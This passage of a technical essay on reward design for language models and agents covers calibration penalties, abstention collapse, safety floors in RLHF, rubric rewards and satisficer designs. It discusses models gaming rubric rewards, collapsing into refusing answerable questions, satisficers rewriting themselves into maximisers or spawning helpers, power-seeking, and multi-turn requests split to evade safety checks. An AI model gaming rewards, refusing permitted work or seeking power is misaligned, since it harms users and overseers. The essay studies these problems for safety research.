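| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same kind of problem | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
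| Mathematics, five other datasets | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The Brier penalty greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy on the kind of problem the model had trained on. The result also held for two other models trained on HotpotQA, though for Qwen3-8B the calibration error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Training on correctness alone reduced calibration error on familiar problems, from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA, because the model was right more often. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nearly all its answers had a stated confidence between 90% and 100%. When confidence is always 100%, calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, which was also 0.37 here. On unfamiliar datasets, where accuracy rose less, calibration error grew.

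The improvement came mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The model with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. Adding the analysis reduced the error to 0.03 but more than doubled the output's length.

A designer who can't change the reward can instead train a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. Damani and colleagues did this for a correctness-only model, using a second 7B model, and got a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics. On familiar problems, this nearly matches the Brier penalty, but it requires running two models and did worse on most measures on unfamiliar problems. Neither approach is reliable on unfamiliar problems, where the average calibration errors of 0.21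 and 0.25 are still large.

### When a model learns to decline everything

If a model states its confidence, a developer can choose the threshold for answering after training. For example, if a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a correct answer gains, the system can withhold every answer with a stated confidence below 75%. Other researchers have built the threshold into training, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for declining. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained this way can end up declining even the questions it can answer.

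Suppose k = 3, and a model is right 95% of the time on half its training questions and 10% of the time on the rest. On average, answering earns 0.80 on an easy question and loses 2.60 on a hard one. The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.40 over the whole set. Answering everything averages −0.90, and declining everything earns 0.

A model that starts by answering every question has to learn to tell easy questions from hard ones, but it can also raise its average reward by becoming less likely to answer at all. The same parameters affect how likely it is to answer every question, so the large losses on hard questions can make it less likely to answer easy ones too. As this happens, the average reward rises from −0.90 towards 0, so the training curve looks like progress.

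Once the model has almost stopped answering, little pulls it back. Let a be the probability of answering, which the model computes by passing an internal score v through a sigmoid curve. The training signal on v for one question is

a(1 − a) · [p − k(1 − p) − β(v − v₀)]

Here v₀ is the reference model's score and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The first part of the bracket is the average gain from answering, and the last is the KL penalty's pull towards the reference model. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.00001 when a is 0.00001. A model that never answers gets no reward from which to learn to answer. The KL penalty's pull also fades because the penalty is averaged over the model's own outputs, which no longer include answers.

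The KL penalty is also too small to deter the model from refusing everything. If the reference model answers 88% of questions, refusing all of them gives a KL divergence of about 2.1. Che and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.001 and 0.05, so the penalty is at most about 0.1, far less than the 0.90 per question that the model avoids losing.

In their analysis, the collapse requires three conditions: answering everything loses reward on average, the questions share the parameters that control willingness to answer, and declining is one of the actions that training rewards. A developer can check the first condition before training, because it holds whenever the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below k/(1 + k), which is 75% when k = 3.

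Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the size of the penalty k matters only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. When a model rarely answers, most groups contain at most one answer, and training then reinforces a right answer exactly as strongly as it discourages a wrong one, whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues point out that this moves the effective threshold to 50%. A designer who sets k = 4.5 to require 82% confidence could then train the model to answer questions it gets right only 60% of the time.

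To test the collapse itself, they used an algorithm without this division. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions that met the first condition, and the model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. They tracked 500 separate questions that the model answered correctly 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002, although the model could still answer them when forced.

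A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard training questions and left everything else the same. The median then stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that losses on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward contributed nothing to the training signal and the KL penalty contributed almost nothing.

In a single run with a 7B model, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. The collapse is therefore not always permanent, but a developer who stopped training during those 6,000 steps would have had a model that refused almost everything.

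The proposed fix is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The system declines to answer only in deployment, when the reported confidence is below the chosen threshold. The reward is the one Damani and colleagues use, except that correctness counts double. The extra weight matters most on hard questions. If the model has probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward with equal weights is p². This barely rises when p is near zero, so the model gains little from small improvements. With double weight, the expected reward is p + p², which rises about as fast as p when p is near zero.

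With this reward, the share of questions on which the 1.5B model's confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7B model cleared the threshold on 98% of questions and reached 94% accuracy. However, Che and colleagues used a simple trained probe to read confidence from the models' internal activity, so these results do not show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

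Che and colleagues also built the training mixtures to meet the conditions for collapse, so the experiments do not show how often collapse happens in ordinary training. Two other methods, TruthRL and TIAR, directly reward declining to answer and reportedly reduce false statements without widespread refusal. Che and colleagues suggest that this is because both used k = 1, which makes answering worthwhile at only 50% confidence, and probably trained on questions where answering did not lose reward on average. A developer who uses an error penalty should at least track how often the model answers questions it is known to get right, since the average reward can rise throughout a collapse.

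### Explanations that shrink

Grading only the answer can also lead a model to stop explaining its reasoning. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether content broke a written policy. The models worked through the policy step by step before giving a verdict. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some of what remained was almost meaningless.

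The text became shorter here even though nobody had asked for brevity, unlike with the length limits described earlier. Liu, Lu and colleagues call the result reward hacking, because the models went straight to the verdict without learning the structure of the task. It also fits the description of neglect, since the verdicts were genuine and the explanation earned no reward. The reward did not depend on length, so something else must have shortened the text, and the training had no KL penalty to counter it. One possible cause is a length-related bias in GRPO's updates, which the researchers tried to reduce by changing how they normalised rewards.

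Automated checks found fewer factual errors as the text got shorter, but the researchers attribute most of the drop to the lower word count. If each factual claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, an explanation with ten claims has a 65% chance of containing at least one error. With two claims, the chance falls to 19%, even though each claim is just as likely to be wrong.

Longer explanations were not necessarily better. When the researchers trained a model on worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning, its explanations kept a clear structure but contained more factual errors. It defended the expected verdict with plausible arguments that the policy or the content did not support, and such an explanation might leave a reader worse off than having none.

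To restore the reasoning, Liu, Lu and colleagues added a reward for staying within a target length range. They then added a rubric reward for reasoning that applied the policy correctly, as determined by a language model or human annotations. In one task, this meant checking whether the model had properly compared two profile pictures. The table shows the results on another task as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model catches most violations and raises few false alarms. The ranges in brackets show the reported uncertainty.

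| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| With target length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| With target length and rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The target length alone did not help one model and may have helped the other. The rubric helped both, though the ranges overlap. This suggests that adding text does little for accuracy unless the text contains relevant checks. But the rubric also gave the model information about the policy that the verdicts did not contain, and the model might have learned as much from it without writing a longer explanation. The rubric result therefore doesn't prove that the lost text was useful.

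A test by Liu, Lu and colleagues provides better evidence that some text helps. The model gave a first decision, answered specific questions about the content, such as whether it included a web address, and then decided again. The researchers set the system so that 90% of the items it flagged were real violations. At that setting, it caught 59% of all violations with the intermediate questions, compared with 5% using the usual method. They attribute the gain to less extreme confidence scores, which make it easier to separate doubtful cases from clear ones.

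None of these scores measures how useful an explanation is to a moderator or to someone whose post the system has removed. These readers may need only one sentence that names the rule and the part of the post that broke it, so shortening an explanation from 250 words to 50 could improve it if that sentence remained. A direct test would show human reviewers the model's decisions with and without its explanations and count how many wrong decisions they caught in each case.

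## Safety floors under a reward for helpfulness

Meta's moderation models judged users' posts, but developers also have to keep an assistant's own answers safe. One design rewards the assistant for helpfulness as long as a safety score stays above a floor, so making an answer safer adds no reward once it clears the floor.

Designers want a safety floor because the safest answer is usually a refusal. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A careful explanation scores 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.80 for safety, while a bare refusal scores 0.05 and 0.98. If the reward is helpfulness plus w times safety, the refusal gets the higher reward whenever w is above about 4.4. If the reward is helpfulness alone with a safety floor of 0.5, both answers meet the floor and the explanation gets the higher reward.

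In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried seven fixed weights on harm, between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Even weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than their own method, which sets a limit on harm instead of a fixed weight.

### Llama 2's combined reward

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early version of the floor, which Meta used to train a family of chat models. One reward model scored each answer for safety and another scored it for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. Meta had also tagged the prompts that might draw unsafe answers. The combined reward was

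R = safety score, if the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15

R = helpfulness score, otherwise

The table works three invented answers to the cleaning question through this rule.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward, untagged prompt | Reward, tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to make a toxic gas | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lists the reactions with no warnings | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
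| Explains what to keep apart and why | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Without a tag, the list with no warnings earns the most, although its safety score is barely above the floor. With a tag, the careful explanation earns the most of the three, but a bare refusal with a safety score of 0.98 would earn more, because the reward for safety on tagged prompts has no upper threshold.

Switching between two scores can also lower an unhelpful answer's reward when the answer becomes safer. If an answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.05 for helpfulness, raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 lowers its reward from 0.14 to 0.05. Meta rescaled the combined score before training, but this kept the answers in the same order.

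The safety model's errors matter more. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low. The other 45% were not caught by the floor, so on an untagged prompt they would have received their full helpfulness score. On a tagged prompt, they would still have received a low reward if their safety score was low.

Training could make these errors more common. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to untagged prompts are unsafe, and 45% of those pass, as do all the safe answers. The model then produces 4.5 unsafe passing answers for every 90 safe ones. Harmful answers can look more helpful because they do what the user asked, so suppose the unsafe ones score 0.2 higher for helpfulness. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of unsafe to safe passing answers by e², or about 7.4. If the failing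 answers almost disappear, the unsafe share of all answers rises from 10% to about 27%, and nearly all of those unsafe answers have passing safety scores.

Meta measured the classification errors, but this amplification is only a calculation, and there is some evidence against it. Meta compared its reward models with human ratings and with a more general reward model, and did not see the scores drift away from human preferences. Meta kept retraining the reward models on new human comparisons, which may have helped.

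### A limit on average harm

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to meet a safety limit. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and they ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a cost model on the safety labels and harmlessness rankings. Its score C is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones, and it gets lower as answers get safer.

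The goal was C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to (average C) + d ≤ 0

Here d is a setting that makes the limit stricter. A multiplier that rose and fell during training enforced the limit, as in the robot experiments.

Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, went through three rounds of training with this method, with new attack prompts collected between rounds. Human labellers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The model was already safe enough in that round, so training mostly raised helpfulness while holding harmlessness steady, as it should under a threshold.

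However, a version of the cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified only 85.83% of test answers as safe or unsafe. The low rate of harmful answers is more convincing than the cost model's scores because people judged those answers.

### A hinge on every answer

A limit on the average has the same weakness here as in robot control, because very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though its second answer is harmful.

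The paper's method, RePO, replaces C with max(0, C), a hinge penalty on each answer. The table applies both measures to the paper's example and two invented variations.

| Costs of the two answers | Average cost | Average hinge |
|---|---|---|
| −10 and 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| −10 and 10 | 0 | 5 |
| −1 and −1 | −1 | 0 |

All three pairs meet the average limit, even the second, where the harmful answer is twice as bad. While the multiplier is positive, training on average cost favors the first pair over the third, because its average cost is lower (−2.5 versus −1). Under the hinge, only the third pair avoids a penalty, and making the first answer safer would not reduce the penalty for the other two.

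RePO scores an answer that meets the safety limit only on its helpfulness. If the answer's harm score is above the limit of zero, RePO also subtracts λ for each unit above it. The weight λ grows as long as any sampled answer is over the limit, up to a maximum, and never falls. In Safe RLHF, the corresponding weight falls whenever the average harm score is within the limit, even if some answers are still harmful.

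Peng and colleagues compared the average limit with the hinge on a model whose average cost was already below zero, though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the hinge reduced the number of unsafe answers, while training with the average limit did not improve safety further. This is the most direct evidence that offsetting happens in training.

They also compared finished models. SACPO, the third method in the table, trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other, without a reinforcement learning loop. The third and fourth columns are based on the cost model, and the last is based on GPT-4's judgement on a partly different set of prompts.

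| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Answers within the limit | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
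| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF left the Llama model with an average cost well below zero, yet 23% of its answers were over the limit, compared with under 9% for RePO. RePO also slightly raised both models' helpfulness scores, while Safe RLHF lowered them.

The same cost model guided the training and produced the figures for answers within the limit, so those figures may partly reflect its errors. GPT-4's judgements are more independent and rank Safe RLHF and RePO in the same order, but GPT-4 also judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe. A hinge stops safe answers to some prompts from offsetting unsafe answers to others, but it doesn't penalize harmful answers that the cost model scores below zero.

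*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of meeting its limit on average cost, and adds a probabilistic one. A guarantee about the average would still allow low-cost responses to offset high-cost ones. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a method called RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead.

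*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that errors in the estimated safety margin matter more as a policy approaches its limit. Under a logarithmic barrier, for example, the push away from the limit is inversely proportional to the margin. Overestimating a margin of 1 by 0.1 weakens the push by 9%, but the same error in a margin of 0.2 weakens it by a third. The argument is theoretical, and a plain hinge has no such barrier.

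### Do answers settle at the floor?

If extra safety earns no reward and reduces helpfulness, answers should barely meet the safety floor. RePO's average costs of −13.85 and −12.43 were instead far below its limit of zero, meaning its answers were safer than required on average. This may be because ordinary refusals score far below zero, so a model that learns to refuse harmful requests ends up well below the limit. The averages could still hide a cluster of barely acceptable answers.

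*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* provides the closest evidence for settling at the floor, though it applies its floor while the model generates text, without further training. For each new token, the method estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be after each of the ten most likely candidates. It then gives harmlessness roughly the weight needed to meet the floor. The floor applies separately to each prompt, so a very safe answer to one cannot offset a harmful answer to another. But because the floor applies to an expected score, safe continuations of an answer can still offset harmful ones.

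The researchers set the harmlessness floor at −12, where GPT-4 judged the answers at least as harmless as the baseline model's in half of the comparisons. Another method, MOD, maximises a weighted sum with no floor. Its answers were more harmless but less helpful, with a gap of 22.3% in GPT-4's helpfulness comparisons. Raising the floor made answers less helpful. It also made them slightly more harmless at first, but further increases had little effect on harmlessness.

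This shows that the method gives up harmlessness above the floor to gain helpfulness, as its designers intended, but it does not show how close individual answers were to the floor. Until someone checks whether a trained assistant's answers bunch near its safety floor, the idea that they do remains mostly a prediction.

### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

Developers have often trained models to choose between complying with and refusing requests that might be harmful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that this choice can depend heavily on wording. They gave OpenAI's o3 two versions of a request for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the version that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

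OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, scores the final answer with

r = h · s

Helpfulness, h, and safety, s, are both scored between 0 and 1. An answer that fully complies with the safety policy has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and minor violations fall in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in this direction, prompted by evidence that training focused on refusals can be shallow and brittle.

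The product has a ceiling on safety but no strict floor. The table gives four invented answers to a request for dangerous technical details.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with some details it should leave out | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Safe overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The safe overview receives six times the reward of the refusal, so the reward discourages refusing everything. But the overview with too much detail receives slightly more than the safe one. In general, a violation increases the reward if it multiplies helpfulness by more than 1/s, which is about 1.43 when s = 0.7. A strict floor at s = 1 would have given the overly detailed overview no reward.

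Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe as the refusal-trained model on benign and malicious prompts. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored an average of more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

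Safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe, and unsafe answers did become less harmful across all types of prompt. Both findings fit a reward that penalises minor violations only slightly, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the matched models on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. If that model had improved its scores only by exploiting OpenAI's safety grader, these reviewers should have found its answers more harmful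 than the refusal-trained model's.

The differences between o3 and GPT-5 were larger. On prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But those models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the matched pair is better evidence of the reward's effect.

### Vetoes and the harms a score leaves out

Developers can also build a safety floor from a rubric, a list of criteria that a language-model judge checks one by one, instead of a single safety score. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) explains that rewards such as passing tests or matching a known answer largely confine training to tasks with outcomes that a program can check. Developers can use rubrics for other tasks. Each criterion usually earns its full weight or nothing, so once the judge accepts it,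 further improvement on that criterion earns no more reward.

The usual rubric reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tells rubric writers to mark safety checks as essential if leaving them out would invalidate the answer, but a weighted sum does not make any criterion mandatory. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) observes that an answer can miss a critical criterion and recover the reward by meeting easier ones. Peng and colleagues found the same kind of offset between prompts.

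Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives a weight of 5 to a warning about a dangerous drug interaction and 1 to each of eight minor points. An answer with the warning and two minor points scores 7/13, or 0.54. An answer with all eight minor points and no warning scores 8/13, or 0.62. A veto sets the reward to zero if the warning is missing, so the first answer would then score higher.

*V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a veto to train models that answer questions about images. If a checker confirms that an answer contains a listed failure, the answer loses its credit for both the final result and the positive criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers a milder option, which groups related criteria and gives credit only if the answer meets every criterion in a group.

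A veto is a step penalty, so GRPO may learn nothing from a prompt if every sampled answer triggers it. A mistaken veto would also reject good answers, much as faulty tests reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a check that could catch some of these mistakes. The check treats an essential criterion as faulty if the reference answer does not meet it, and keeps only criteria that a majority of the rubric-writing models agree on.

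A veto or a floor covers only the harms that the score measures. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only single exchanges, so someone could ask for a dangerous procedure in ten parts, each harmless enough to pass. Yuan and colleagues describe attacks that start with general questions and move towards operational details, but neither group's experiment measured how a safety floor affects harmful requests spread over several exchanges.

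*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on rubric rewards and found that ordinary quality was neglected. According to the summary in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, so adding material earned more reward than leaving out errors.

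Safety criteria can have the same flaw. In that study, 8.4% of the weight went to items such as advising the user to consult a doctor. The survey argues that a model could meet them by adding a standard disclaimer to an otherwise careless answer, but gives no figure for how often this happened.

*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects in a rubric before training begins. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. A developer who combined this with a veto would need to exempt the veto from dropout, since an answer that violated the veto could otherwise earn full reward whenever the veto was left out.

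## Agents designed to stop at enough

An assistant with a safety floor still tries to be as helpful as it can. Some researchers have proposed giving an AI agent a threshold for its main goal as well, so that it stops trying to improve once it has done enough. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If the agent only had to make a modest profit, many ordinary trades would be enough, and the hope is that it would choose one of those.

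Researchers call an agent that accepts a good enough result a satisficer, after Simon's term. They use the word for several designs, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to another.

### Three kinds of satisficer

Suppose an agent makes paperclips, and nine are enough. Let x be the number it makes, and let E be the average over all possible outcomes.

A capped agent maximises E[min(x, 9)], where x is the number of paperclips, so paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing. A floor agent accepts any plan with E[x] of at least 9. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) uses this definition, and *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning* (Michel, 2024) studies learners with the same aim. A target agent tries to make E[x] equal 9. Dumas (2023) chose this version in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* because a maximiser would count as a satisficer under Simon's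 definition.

| Plan | Average | Average with the cap | Capped agent | Floor agent | Target agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | Joint best | Accepts | Accepts |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0.1% chance of 9,000, otherwise none | 9 | 0.009 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| A million for certain | 1,000,000 | 9 | Joint best | Accepts | Rejects |

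None of the three agents will always choose the modest plan. The capped agent is indifferent between nine paperclips and a million, and the target agent accepts a long shot because it considers only the average number of paperclips. An agent that lost reward for every paperclip by which the actual number differed from nine would choose only the modest plan.

### Indifference, and the step to a maximiser

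An agent with several adequate plans needs a rule for choosing between them. In the discussion under Armstrong's essay, one reader objects that a satisficer isn't well defined until someone specifies this rule. The rule can matter more than the threshold. Suppose 5% of the adequate plans are harmful, and the harmful ones make the most paperclips. An agent that picks an adequate plan at random does harm 5% of the time, while a maximiser always does. If the target is so high that most adequate plans are harmful, picking at random is little better than maximising.

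Another reply in the discussion considers a rule that once the agent's expected total reaches the threshold, the agent must never let it fall below. The agent could satisfy this rule by blinding itself or switching itself off at that point, since its estimate could never fall without new information.

Armstrong objects that a floor agent has a very easy way to meet its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected result, so

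E[x, if a maximiser is at work] ≥ E[x, if a satisficer is at work]

If an agent's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it may be easier for the agent to rewrite itself than to follow the plan. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless they have very well programmed rules against rewriting themselves.

A reader supplied an example in which an agent can succeed only by rewriting itself. Sally, a floor agent with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she declines those, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her average before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would decline the 9 and average exactly 9 overall, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser to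 meet her target.

But 9 is also the highest average that any strategy in this game can reach, so only a maximiser's choices can meet the target. With a target of 8.5, Sally could stay as she is. A capped agent would also have no reason to rewrite itself, because it values 9 and 10 equally. Armstrong's argument is strongest for floor agents with demanding targets. When the target is easy, the argument doesn't show that the agent would become a maximiser, only that its goal permits it to, which is still worrying.

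A related worry from the same discussion, which also applies to capped agents, is that an agent might build a helper to gather resources and the helper might continue after the agent has met its target. A target agent at least has a reason to avoid building a helper that would overshoot.

### The price of near-certainty

An agent whose reward is capped at a threshold gains nothing from exceeding it, but still gains from becoming more certain of reaching it. Armstrong mentions an agent that obsessively counts the paperclips it already has. Other ways of becoming more certain could do more damage.

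Suppose an agent must get at least 1,000 doses of vaccine to a clinic by Friday, for a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An ordinary truck arrives in time 99% of the time. If the agent also has the roads closed to other traffic, the chance rises to 99.9%, but 50,000 people each lose two hours. The agent closes the roads, because this raises its expected reward from 0.99 to 0.999 and the reward doesn't include other people's time. Over 1,000 deliveries, closing the roads prevents nine failures and causes about 11 million hours of delay for each one prevented.

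The threshold removed any reason to deliver more than 1,000 doses. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would add only 0.0009 to the reward, but even that is enough reason to act if nothing counts against it. A small penalty in the reward can stop this, just as it limited the safety margins under noise. If closing the roads reduced the reward by 0.01, the agent would lose more than the 0.009 it gained and would send the truck without closing them. The penalty has to apply to the harmful action. Penalizing fuel use would not help, because closing a road uses almost no fuel.

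A floor agent that needs only a 99% chance of success has no reason to close the roads to make success more certain, but it would also accept a plan that closed them, because it is indifferent between plans that meet the threshold.

Drastic plans can also make success less likely. Another of Armstrong's readers points out that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world because the attempt would provoke opposition and could fail. If closing the roads led the police to stop the truck 2% of the time, the agent would do better to leave the roads open. This protection weakens as an agent becomes better at overcoming opposition.

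### Goals that favour keeping options open

Alex Turner had argued that, for most goals, the best plan keeps the agent running and its options open. Turner's essay *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power* (2021) extends this result from maximisers to other kinds of agent. It replaces optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choices towards many different outcomes.

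An agent can tend to stay active without maximising anything. Suppose it can reach five outcomes, one by shutting down and four by staying active. Two of the five are good enough, and the agent picks one of those two at random. Averaged over the ten possible pairs of good-enough outcomes, the agent stays active 80% of the time, because four of the five outcomes require it.

The result depends on two assumptions and a particular definition of "most goals". First, the agent's choice must depend only on how good the outcomes are, so that if two outcomes swapped values, the agent would swap its choices too. Second, staying active must make several times as many outcomes available as shutting down, meaning that the outcomes after shutdown have several separate counterparts among the other outcomes. "Most goals" means most ways of shuffling the same values among the outcomes, not most of the goals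 that training is likely to produce.

A designer can deliberately violate the first assumption. If the agent in the example chooses shutdown whenever it is good enough, it shuts down in 40% of cases instead of 20%. If all five outcomes are good enough, it always shuts down. Turner's argument is therefore a reason to worry about satisficers that break ties at random and to give satisficers a cautious default.

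### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer specifies how to choose among good plans. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

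The quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If π(a) is its probability of choosing action a, γ(a) is the base probability and c(a) is a cost that is never negative, then

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) c(a)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, even if nobody has measured that harm. If human dispatchers would close the roads in one delivery out of 10,000, the quantilizer would close them in at most one out of 1,000. The average delay would be at most 100 hours per delivery, compared with 100,000 hours for the capped agent. The bound also applies to building a maximiser, so a quantilizer will rarely build one if people rarely do.

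MIRI acknowledges that much depends on the base distribution, and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One possible reason is that the bound multiplies across decisions. If an agent makes ten separate decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, so a plan that no person would carry out can emerge from steps that each look fairly normal. Applying the rule once to whole plans avoids this, but requires a realistic distribution over those plans.

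How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to an author writing in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Some existing methods similarly limit how much more likely an output can become than it is under the reference model. Best-of-n sampling makes no output more than n times as likely, because it can only return an output that it has sampled. With a KL penalty of weight β and a reward between 0 and B, the optimal policy makes no output more than e^(B/β) times as likely. For B = 1, this limit is about 7.4 when β = 0.5 and about 485 million when β = 0.05, which is too high to offer practical protection. These limits help only if the reference model rarely produces harmful outputs.

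### Safety up to a threshold, then the task

Vamplew and colleagues developed a method for agents that have a safety objective as well as a task. It uses thresholded lexicographic ordering, which compares actions on safety first, treating every value at or above a threshold as equal, and breaks ties by task reward. With a safety threshold of −10, an action that scores −9 for safety and 20 for the task beats one that scores 0 and 19, and also one that scores −11 and 1,000. The agent therefore gives up any safety beyond the threshold for the smallest gain on the task, as the best permitted policy did in robot control.

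Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, argue that designers may not know the right threshold in advance. They tested several smooth alternatives, and the most successful transforms each objective's value x before adding them up:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

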